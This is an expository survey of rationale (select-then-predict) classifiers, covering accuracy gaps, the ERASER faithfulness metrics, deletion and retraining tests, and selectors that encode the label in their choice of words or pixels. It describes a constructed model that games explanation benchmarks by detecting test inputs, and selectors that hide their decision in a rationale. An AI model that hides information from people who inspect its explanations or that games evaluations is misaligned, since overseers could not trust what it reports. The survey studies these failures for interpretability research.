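Selecting first might help a model on unfamiliar text by removing distractions, or hurt it by removing the words it now needs. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained models on one set of reviews and tested them on two others without retraining, for 12 pairs in all. They used BERT for FRESH and a small recurrent network for the design of Bastings and colleagues, each with a full-text classifier of the same kind for comparison. Some of the F1 scores, with gradient-scaled attention for FRESH, were:

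| Trained on → tested on | BERT, full text | FRESH | Recurrent, full text | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST → Yelp | 87.9 | 88.1 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Amazon groceries → instruments | 64.5 | 63.8 | 55.9 | 57.4 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 91.0 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 47.2 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 88.6 | 78.0 | 84.5 | 73.3 |
| Yelp → SST | 86.8 | 59.3 | 80.4 | 72.4 |

The design of Bastings and colleagues was not significantly worse than full text in nine of the 12 pairs, and the same was true of FRESH in five. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that select-then-predict models perform "surprisingly well" outside their domain. That reading is generous, because a test with five training runs per model can miss a real difference, and one of the nine pairs is IMDB → Yelp, where both recurrent models did worse than random guessing would on two equal classes. FRESH was significantly worse than full text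 in more pairs, but it scored higher than the Bastings design in 11 of the 12 because BERT is the stronger base model.

The worst result was for FRESH trained on Yelp's business reviews and tested on SST, where its error was about three times that of the full-text model. Gradient-scaled attention, the best of the five scoring rules within each domain, was the worst for this pair. Chrysostomou and Aletras suspect that models trained on Yelp's 476,000 reviews learn features specific to that domain. In the sentence "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the Yelp model gave most weight to "behavior", while models trained on film reviews picked out "funny". A full-text classifier with the same bias would still receive "funny", but a predictor that receives only the selected words might not.

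### Gaps measured in 2025 and 2026

The FRESH comparison and the tests outside the training domain date from 2020 and 2022, and their models were BERT or small recurrent networks. More recent experiments show small losses on film reviews and larger ones on harder tasks. Dai and Goebel report the following accuracies, with about 10% of the words selected for IMDB film reviews and 15% of the patches for images:

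| Task | Model | Full input | Select-then-predict | With guidance from a larger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT Base | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| IMDB | BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Base | 98.4% | 96.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT Tiny | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Base | 94.7% | 83.0% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT Tiny | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% |

ViT, the vision transformer, reads an image as a grid of patches. Within each family, the larger model loses less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the smallest model loses 17.1 points and the teacher recovers 13.9 of them, so most of the loss came from training difficulty, not from the missing patches. But on CIFAR-100, which Dai and Goebel sorted into 20 classes, even the largest model's error rises from 5.3% to 17.0%. On IMDB, the guided BERT Small beats its full-text version, though the full-text version had no teacher.

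Brinner and Zarrieß found that every select-then-predict model whose classification score they report scored lower than an ordinary classifier, and that adding modules did not reliably reduce the loss. On 954 abstracts about invasive species, each labelled with the hypotheses it addresses, the ordinary classifier had an F1 of 0.776 and the basic two-module design 0.753. A three-module version, which also trains the selector to leave no useful evidence among the unselected words, scored 0.703, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.654 and 0.618. On film reviews, the ordinary classifier scored 0.965 and the select-then-predict models scored between 0.930 and 0.955.

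On MultiRC, Liu and colleagues reached an accuracy of 67.1% with about 19% of the text, close to FRESH's F1 of 0.67 five years earlier. They give no full-text result, so their experiment does not measure how much accuracy is lost by selecting first. They also consider accuracy a poor measure of a rationale and prefer overlap with human highlights. Dai and Goebel take the opposite view. If a model has learned to predict cancer from a hospital's name, they argue, the name is a good rationale because it lets users see what the prediction is based on and that they shouldn't trust it.

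These experiments still use BERT, vision transformers and small recurrent networks, so they show more about the effect of better training than of stronger models. The larger encoders narrow the accuracy gap within each family, but none of the experiments measures that gap for a current large language model.

*Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result, but on an easier task than deciding from the selected evidence alone. It measures how little evidence is enough to reproduce a decision the model has already made. The full model first predicts an intensive-care patient's outcome from all the data, and a search then looks for a few hourly measurements and pieces of radiology reports that reproduce its decision and its probability. With as few as five of these items, the system keeps over 98% of the full model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks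 a random positive case above a random negative one. Because chance alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, 98% sounds closer to the full model than it is. X-ray and heart-trace data also reach the predictor without passing through the selection.

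## What do the ERASER tests measure?

An accurate system may still give a rationale that makes no sense to people, or one that had no effect on its decision. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, built a benchmark to measure both problems. The name stands for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning. It combines seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for the correct label:

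| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Share marked as rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Find a treatment's effect in a full clinical-trial article | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from Wikipedia | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
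| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer to a question | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice commonsense question | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 27.3% |

### Agreement with people

The simplest ERASER scores compare a system's rationale with the human one. Suppose an annotator marks "only disappointed that it's so short" in the review about Iran, and the system selects "Iran, only disappointed". The two spans share two words and together cover seven, so their intersection over union (IOU) is 2/7, or 0.29. ERASER counts a match only above 0.5, so this selection scores 0 on IOU F1. Token F1 gives partial credit. The annotator marked two of the three words the system selected, and the system selected two of the six words the annotator marked, so the token F1 is 0.44.

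Neither score uses the model's decision process, so both measure only plausibility. A system could decide from the word "Iran" and then select exactly the words the annotator marked. A system can also score low because annotators often mark only enough evidence to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive highlights for some of the test documents.

Their first results show how loosely accuracy and agreement are connected. They tested the design of Lei and colleagues with and without human highlights in training, and a "BERT-to-BERT" pipeline in which one model learns from human highlights to pick sentences and another classifies them:

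| Dataset | System | Task F1 | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Lei, with highlights | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Lei, labels only | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | BERT-to-BERT | 0.708 | 0.455 | 0.468 |
| Movie Reviews | Lei, with highlights | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| | Lei, labels only | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.322 |
| | BERT-to-BERT | 0.860 | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| MultiRC | Lei, with highlights | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.456 |
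| | Lei, labels only | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | BERT-to-BERT | 0.633 | 0.416 | 0.412 |

On Evidence Inference, the pipeline is much better at both classifying and finding the evidence. But it also used a stronger language model, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, while the Lei systems used older word vectors because the articles were too long for their BERT version. MultiRC separates classifying from finding evidence more clearly, since token F1 ranges from 0 to 0.456 while task F1 hardly changes.

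### Deleting the rationale, or everything else

ERASER's two tests of faithfulness change the input and run the model again. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that the model gives to class j, the class it predicts from the full text x. With r as the rationale and x∖r as the text without it,

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the model loses confidence without the rationale. Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the rationale alone keeps the model confident. Suppose a classifier gives the review about Iran an 0.80 probability of being negative:

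| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "disappointed" | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| "interesting" | 0.90 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.75 |

"Disappointed" does well on both tests. Its sufficiency is negative because the model is more certain without "interesting", which counts against the decision. The negative comprehensiveness of "interesting" is a bad sign, since deleting the supposed reason for the decision made the model more confident in that decision.

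Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a fixed set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete (or keep) the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. If the deletions lower the probability by 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, the average comprehensiveness is 0.34. Definitions vary between papers, and Sun counts how often the predicted label changes or stays the same, ignoring shifts in probability that don't change the label. Under this definition, high sufficiency is good.

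DeYoung and colleagues applied the averaged tests to a single film-review classifier with an F1 of 0.970, using several ways of scoring its words. One was LIME, which deletes words at random many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. AUPRC measures how highly each method ranks the words that people marked:

| Source of scores | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
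| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three real methods, attention agrees most with people but has the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME agrees least and has the highest. The classifier is the same in every row, so the differences come from the scores alone.

Comparing scores across classifiers is riskier. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. If every feature is present, the weights explain each model perfectly. But deleting features one at a time, most important first, gives an average comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies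 mostly on one feature. The paper proposes rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the features could achieve for that model and input.

### What a deletion shows about cause

When experimenters delete words, they intervene on the input, setting X to x∖r and observing Y. In a predict-then-justify system, the effect follows the path X→Y, and the rationale R plays no part in it. Good scores are evidence that the highlighted words influence the model, even if the system chose the highlight after making its prediction. Testing whether a rationale causes the answer requires changing the rationale while keeping the input fixed, as in the swap test or in edits to written reasoning.

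A justification can be built to score well on these tests. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a search for the words that directly optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a prediction the model has already made. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal developed another search, which starts from random selections and keeps any change that improves the score. On BoolQ it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.73, compared with 0.52 for LIME.

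Conversely, a rationale that fully determines the output can score poorly on comprehensiveness. If someone deletes "disappointed" from the review and reruns a select-then-predict system, the selector may pick "short" instead and the label may stay negative. Comprehensiveness is then close to zero, although "disappointed" was all the predictor received the first time. Sufficiency is uninformative here too, because the same predictor given the same rationale must produce the same output, which makes the score zero by construction. DeYoung and colleagues did not run the deletion tests on select-then-predict systems, which they regard as inherently faithful. The tests also would not reliably reveal encoding, which other researchers designed EVAL-X and STRIPE-X to detect.

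Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a model's scores can be raised without changing its explanations or its predictions on full texts. They trained a detector to distinguish full texts from rationales and from texts with the rationale removed. Full texts went to the original model. For a detected rationale, the system reported complete confidence in the predicted label, and for a text without its rationale it reported none. On film reviews with attention-based highlights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights reached 0.65, more than any highlighting method scored without the detector. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a detector, but the result proves that a model's behaviour on cut-up texts need not reflect how it handles whole ones.

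### Inputs the model never saw in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give a classifier inputs unlike its training data. If it was trained only on complete reviews, its confidence may fall on a review with half the words missing because the input is unfamiliar, even if those words didn't affect its original decision. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, and the accuracy of an image classifier fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the information needed was still in the pictures, but the original classifier could not use it.

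Hase and colleagues think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a given trained model, the deletion certainly caused the drop in confidence, and that a model trained on damaged inputs is a different model. They worry instead that the size of the drop can depend on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose a model learns to classify single words, and a test replaces each word with a special mask symbol that never appeared in training. The importance of every word then depends on the model's response to the symbol, which it never learned from the data, but people expect a word's importance to reflect what the model has learned.

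Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), deletes the features an explanation ranks as most important from both the training and test data, then trains a new model. They treat a larger loss of accuracy as evidence of a better explanation. They checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which mattered, using a ranking that put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

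Because ROAR retrains the model, it no longer tests the one that made the decision. Its results also depend on how many redundant clues the data contains, since the new model can learn to use clues that the original ignored. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) adapts the method to text by recalculating importance after each round of deletion, but notes that large language models would be difficult to retrain this way.

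Retraining scores can also improve when explanations contain less information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps of image classifiers without using the classifiers or the images. Blurring cannot add information about how a model decides, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out whole patches, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered pixels does.

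Hase and colleagues prepare the model for the test by adding a second copy of each training text with most of its words randomly removed. This lowers accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The scores change considerably. On BoolQ, for example, the comprehensiveness of the best highlights found by random search falls from 0.56 to 0.32. Hase and colleagues attribute such changes to how unusual the inputs are for the original model, but Edin and colleagues list this study among those whose comparisons between models may mislead. Some of the fall could occur because the new model relies on more words.

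Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, vary the share of masked words from 0% to 100% in half of each training batch and leave the other half intact. They find no loss of ordinary performance across 16 datasets. They also compare the model's internal activations on the test inputs with those on randomly masked texts, to check that the masking is no longer unusual for the model. The check is needed because the test masks words selected by an explanation, while training masks words at random.

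*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes such preparation in its definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict the effects of changes to the input, and those changes must be of a kind the model saw in training. This is the strongest of the replies because it tests the model that will be used, but the developer has to plan for the test before training. Madsen and colleagues' method also requires a model that already has a mask symbol, so it does not transfer directly to language models that write one word at a time.

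**Optimised masks.** In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) apply the same kind of blended texts as in their single-model system to a classifier that has already been trained. The blends replace words with blank padding, which the classifier learned to ignore in training. For each text, a search adjusts the mask until one blend strongly indicates the predicted class but the reverse blend does not. Penalties favour short rationales and similar values for neighbouring words, and random noise discourages masks that exploit a quirk of the network. The altered texts are still unfamiliar to the classifier, so the padding reduces this problem without removing it. Because the search optimises for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, good scores on those tests are weak evidence that the mask is faithful.

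### Deletion tests on large language models

Language models that classify by following a prompt pose a further difficulty because their answers may not depend on the text at all. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often hiding words changed the predicted label. For the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, hiding the entire input changed fewer than 2% of labels on e-SNLI and FEVER. The models gave nearly the same answer every time, so no choice of words could have scored well on this test.

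The test became more informative after the researchers trained the models on the tasks. On e-SNLI, hiding the words that Llama 3 8B had named as important changed its label in 22% of cases, compared with 28% for random words, 46% for words chosen with gradients and 51% for words marked by human annotators. The annotators had no access to the model's reasoning, so their high score again shows that a deletion test measures the importance of words, regardless of how they were chosen. The model's own score may be low partly because it named fewer words than requested.

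*Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) found smaller differences between rationales from different sources. Four language models first classified a text and then named the words behind their answer. Hiding those words lowered the model's confidence about as much as hiding the words chosen by people or by an attribution method that traces the output back through the network. The attribution method often gave the most weight to the instructions in the prompt, such as the definition of a category, so hiding words in the text had a limited effect.

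Newer versions of the tests avoid all-or-nothing deletion by keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that this can favor methods that assign higher scores. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps an average of 1.8 words and the second only 1.26, so the first may look better because the model receives more words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same average number of words. In this example, taking the square root of the second set of scores gives the first.

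When the output is a passage of text, there may be no label whose probability could change. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write again, either from the selected sentences alone or from the input without them. A second model checks whether the new text still implies the original statement. A statement may still appear after the sentence it came from is deleted, because language models can fill gaps with facts learned in training. For example, a model that writes a person's birthplace after reading it in a biography may write the same birthplace when that sentence is removed.

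## Can the selector decide first and hide its decision in the rationale?

The bottleneck in a select-then-predict system does not guarantee that the predictor uses what the selected words mean. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show this with a system built in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full reviews, and let it label each one positive or negative.
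2. Build a selector that keeps the first word of the review if this hidden label is positive, and the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to reproduce the hidden label from the selected words.

If the hidden label for the review about Iran is negative, the rationale is "Interesting movie". The predictor counts two words and outputs "negative". Cutting the rationale to "Interesting" would turn the label positive, so the rationale causes the output, and the system gets a perfect result on the swap test. The system is also about as accurate as the full-text classifier, because that classifier makes every decision. But the rationale explains nothing, because the selector uses encoding, which means it passes on the label through its choice of words rather than their meaning.

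Users would soon notice that every rationale comes from the start of the review, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a version that is harder to detect. Its selector keeps the three most positive words if the hidden label is positive and the three most negative otherwise. A single network can then learn to imitate the hidden classifier and the selector together, which makes the result look like any other select-then-predict system.

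*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) gives an example in which the rationale is only partly a code. The selector keeps "very" from a review containing "very good", and the predictor outputs 1, the top score. The selector keeps "not" from "not good", and the predictor outputs −0.8. The word "good" affects both scores but appears in neither rationale. Camburu suggests running the whole system again on the rationale alone. The text "very" does not contain "very good", so the system selects nothing and outputs 0 instead of 1, which exposes the code. Unlike ERASER's sufficiency test, this check reruns the selector as well as the predictor. It would probably miss Zheng and colleagues' disguised version, because three strongly negative words tend to get a negative label on their own.

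### A code for ten digits

Nobody has to design such a code, because joint training can reward it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, study systems in which the selector and predictor train together to give the true label a high probability while selecting few features. A feature can be a word or a pixel. Their Lemma 1 proves that the best possible solution selects at most one feature per input, under three conditions:

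- the input fully determines the label;
- there are at least as many features as classes;
- the penalty grows with each selected feature.

The set-up also replaces every unselected feature with a symbol that never occurs in the data, so the predictor's input always shows which features the selector kept.

The proof counts the masks that select at most one feature. With D features, one mask selects nothing and D masks select a single feature, so these masks can encode up to D + 1 classes. The selector predicts the class from the full input and outputs the mask assigned to that class, and the predictor maps the mask back to the class. Since this already gives perfect predictions, selecting more features would only increase the penalty.

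MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has ten classes and 28 × 28 = 784 pixels per picture. A code could use the top row, where the pixels are normally black:

| Digit in the picture | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel selected in the top row | none | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th |

Every selected pixel is black, so the selector can encode the digit only in the pixel's position. Telling ten digits apart takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a choice among 785 masks can carry up to 9.6. If the selector may pick up to two pixels, there are 307,721 masks, so it can encode a set of class probabilities instead of a single digit. Jethani and colleagues use this encoding to extend the result to uncertain labels. For text, selecting at most one word from a 145-word review can carry up to 7.2 bits, and a positive or negative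 label needs only one.

The lemma describes the optimum, which training may never reach. A selector that picks a single feature isn't necessarily encoding the label in its choice, since one word might be enough to determine the label. But a single pixel's value can't identify a handwritten digit, so in MNIST the pixel's position has to encode the digit.

Jethani and colleagues found this in practice with L2X, an existing method that trains the selector and predictor together. Limited to one pixel per picture, L2X classified 96.0% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a model that used whole pictures. To check what the pixels themselves revealed, they developed EVAL-X, a separate network that learns to predict the label from random selections of about half the features. The choice of features is random and can't encode the label, so EVAL-X can only learn from the features' values.

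| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

INVASE and BASE-X also use joint training, while REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' remedy, trains its predictor on random selections. Predictions from L2X's pixels were little more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time. The other gaps are harder to interpret. EVAL-X's training inputs normally contain about 392 pixels, so very small selections are unlike the data it was trained on. The comparison also favours REAL-X because its predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X. A test with chest X-rays gives more independent support. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank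 of 1.08 out of 4, and L2X came last with 3.57.

### Reasons the selector can leave out

A rationale can contain features that matter and still leave out part of the reason for a prediction. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, measured in blood tests, indicates heart injury. A heart scan is informative if the troponin level is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can infer the result from the type of image it receives, so also selecting troponin would add to the penalty without improving the prediction.

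Lemma 2 generalises this to labels that come from a decision tree in which each leaf uses a different set of features. The optimal selector then leaves out any feature that only determines which branch is taken. Jethani and colleagues call these control-flow features.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 features, where one feature determined which others mattered. That feature mattered for every input, but the three jointly trained methods selected it for only 24% to 62% of inputs. REAL-X selected it every time. According to the lemma, joint training should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the higher rates to incomplete optimisation and, for L2X, to a selection limit that left room for extra features.

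### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its users would not expect. The selector may encode its decision in the mask, as with the black pixels, or in an arbitrary property of the selected words, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. The predictor may also have a default class, which it predicts whenever the rationale contains no sign of the other classes.

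They describe a second failure, the dominant selector, in which the words keep their ordinary meaning but serve a hidden decision made on other grounds. The selector that imitates human highlights, and passes on "disappointed" because of "Iran", is their example. Some invented counts show how training can reward this. Suppose 100 reviews contain "disappointed":

| Reviews containing "disappointed" | Negative | Positive |
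|---|---|---|
| Also mention Iran | 45 | 5 |
| Do not mention Iran | 15 | 35 |

If the selector passes "disappointed" to the predictor whenever the word appears in a review, 60% of those reviews are negative. If it passes the word only when the review also mentions Iran, 90% are negative. In the second case, the predictor never receives "Iran", but it correctly learns that "disappointed" in a rationale is a strong sign of a negative review.

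Such a rationale is of little use to someone who wants to dispute a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a long product review that calls a book holder nice, sturdy and too expensive. If the rationale is only "nice", a user cannot check whether sturdiness affected the decision. If the rationale included points for and against, the predictor would at least have to combine conflicting evidence, although the selector could still have chosen points that favor one decision.

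Zheng and colleagues conclude that people need to understand the selector. They argue that the predictor is already a black box, so if the selector is one too, "exactly what about the model is interpretable?" Jacovi and Goldberg instead prefer predict-select-verify, in which the decision explicitly comes first.

### Looking for codes in trained systems

To see whether ordinary systems might contain such codes, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to predict a system's decision from its mask, without any words. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent, with gaps for systems whose training failed.

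| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20News (newsgroup topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

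The masks usually contain some information about the decision but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor uses it. For example, if reviewers tended to put complaints at the end, the highlights in negative reviews would come later even if the selector were not encoding a decision.

Chance is also a weak baseline. In a second test, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the decisions from the text's length and its numbers of capital letters and punctuation marks. On AGNews, these counts gave 41.4% accuracy when taken from the full text, which involves no selection, and between 43.3% and 47.7% when taken from the rationales. Across four datasets, using the rationales instead of the full text raised accuracy by 0.8 to 6.6 points. Selection therefore seems to strengthen such clues, but by much less than the comparison with chance (25%) suggests.

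FRESH's training does less to encourage a code, because Jain and colleagues finish training the support model before they train the predictor. Training therefore never rewards the support model for choosing words that the predictor can decode, and the number of words can't signal the label because the snippet length is fixed. The choice of words can still signal the label that the support model predicts, because the importance scores may depend on that label. For example, "disappointed" might get a high score only when "Iran" has already shifted the support model's prediction towards "negative". The new predictor then learns any regular link between snippets and labels, whether or not training rewarded the support model for creating it.

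Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, provides stronger evidence by using a task in which one part of the input is indispensable. FEVER asks whether a document supports or refutes a claim, which no reader can judge without knowing the claim. Holvoet trained a selector and predictor together, with an added penalty for selecting any words from the claim:

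| System | Share of claim selected | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading claim and document | – | 0.92 |
| Classifier reading the document only | – | 0.56 |
| Select-then-predict, 10% of text | 90% | 0.84 |
| With penalty, 10% of text | 0% | 0.80 |
| With penalty, 20% of text | 0% | 0.78 |

The penalised systems far outperform the classifier that reads only the document, even though their predictors receive only parts of it. The selector also reads the claim, so its choice of words from the document must give the predictor information about the answer. When Holvoet gave the same rationales to the full-text classifier, its accuracy was 0.49, about the same as guessing. That low accuracy could be partly due to the unfamiliar fragments, so the document-only classifier is the better comparison.

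The penalty encouraged these systems to encode their decisions in the rationale, but some did so without it. Across training runs without the penalty, the systems selected from 2% to 94% of the claim. Some that selected only 2% to 4% still reached a test accuracy of 0.75 to 0.77.

### Can people predict the selector?

Zheng et al. tested whether selectors behave in ways that people can follow. They trained models designed by Lei et al. and Bastings et al. on film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, and replaced one word at a time with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative". Human raters judged that 91 of 100 such changes preserved the sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate in all 91. The analysis included only changes that left the system's prediction the same.

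The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for the Bastings design and 22.6% for the Lei design. In the Bastings design, more than 70% of the words that entered or left the rationale were not the replaced word, and were often at least five words away from it.

In a user study, graduate students with machine-learning knowledge first saw ten examples of rationales before and after a word change. They then tried to tell the system's real pair of rationales from a mismatched pair in 20 new examples. They got 45 of 80 answers right, or 56%. Guessing would give 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so their score was close to chance.

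These results show that the selectors are hard to predict, but not that they use a code. A selector choosing between two almost equally good words could switch between them for no important reason. Zheng and colleagues also count a word as selected in the Bastings design whenever its gate is above zero, so a tiny shift in the gate can register as a change. The one-word or two-word code would pass the stability test perfectly, because it selects the same positions whenever the prediction stays the same.

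### Correlations that the selector creates

A code can also arise by accident. Suppose every beer review contains a full stop, and a selector in training happens to pick it from 80% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones. If there are equal numbers of each, a review with a full stop in its rationale is positive with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. The predictor learns this link and becomes more accurate, so training pushes the selector to strengthen the link.

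*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* attributes the problem to a mix-up between two probabilities. P(Y | R) describes how well a pattern R predicts the label in the original data, while P(Y | R, g) describes how well R predicts it after a selector g has chosen when to show R. Developers want the first, but training estimates the second. In one example, which the paper says was chosen for effect, a trained system selected only a full stop from a positive beer review.

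Its main experiment on this point is less convincing. It used a selector trained only to satisfy the length and coherence limits, so the selector chose about 10% of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on beer aroma, but one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The paper presents this as evidence that the first predictor had learned correlations created by the selector.

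However, the 95% is accuracy on the training reviews, and the validation curves show that the predictor did much worse on new ones. A correlation created by the selector should carry over to new reviews, because the same selector chooses the words there, whereas memorised fragments would not. The experiment therefore mostly demonstrates overfitting, which the paper mentions but does not separate from its main claim. The 58% also understates how much the fragments reveal, because the full-text predictor was never trained on fragments.

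The paper's attack experiment is more relevant. It adds a third module, an attacker, that searches each review for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. For example, if the predictor treats full stops as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review. These attacks succeeded very often against the standard design on all three beer datasets. This suggests that the predictor relies on unreliable clues, though some attacks could have succeeded by selecting genuine praise, which a negative review may also contain.

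**Training against the attacker.** The remedy trains the predictor to give both labels a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's selection. Attack success then fell to about 50%. On beer appearance, with 10% of the words selected, the F1 score for overlap with human highlights rose from 48.8 to 57.8, and accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8%. Overlap improved in all nine beer settings, by as little as 0.9 points, but each text result comes from a single random seed.

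This training makes a code less rewarding but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the selector picks a full stop from 100 positive reviews and the attacker picks one from 100 negative reviews. The predictor's targets are 1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, so its best output is their average, 0.75. This is above 0.5, so a full stop still signals "positive". If the selector instead picks a real word of praise that the attacker can find in only 20 negative reviews, the best output rises to (100 + 20 × 0.5)/120 = 0.92. The selector therefore gains by switching to real evidence when the text contains enough of it.

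### Defining encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a general definition. Let v be a set of positions in the text and a the words found there. Let Eᵥ equal 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions, and 0 otherwise. The selector is encoding if, for rationales that occur with more than zero probability, the label Y and Eᵥ are dependent given the words. In that case

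P(Y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) ≠ P(Y | xᵥ = a)

In other words, knowing that the selector chose these words helps predict the label better than the words alone do. In the invented counts above, reviews containing "disappointed" are negative 60% of the time, but those where the selector chose the word are negative 90% of the time. The selector is therefore encoding, even though "disappointed" is a sensible reason. The definition also covers the black pixels and the missing troponin result.

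A selector that always keeps the first ten words is not encoding, because its choice never varies, but its rationales may still be useless. Under the definition, some sensible selectors also encode. If a selector always keeps the strongest opinion word in a review, choosing "good" implies that the review does not contain "terrible", which is extra information about the label. The amount of encoding therefore matters, as well as whether there is any.

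Puli and colleagues use the definition to examine existing scores. One of their examples has three fair coins, a, b and c. With 90% probability, the label matches a if c is heads and b if c is tails. An encoding selector reads c and then shows only a or only b, whichever the label is likely to match.

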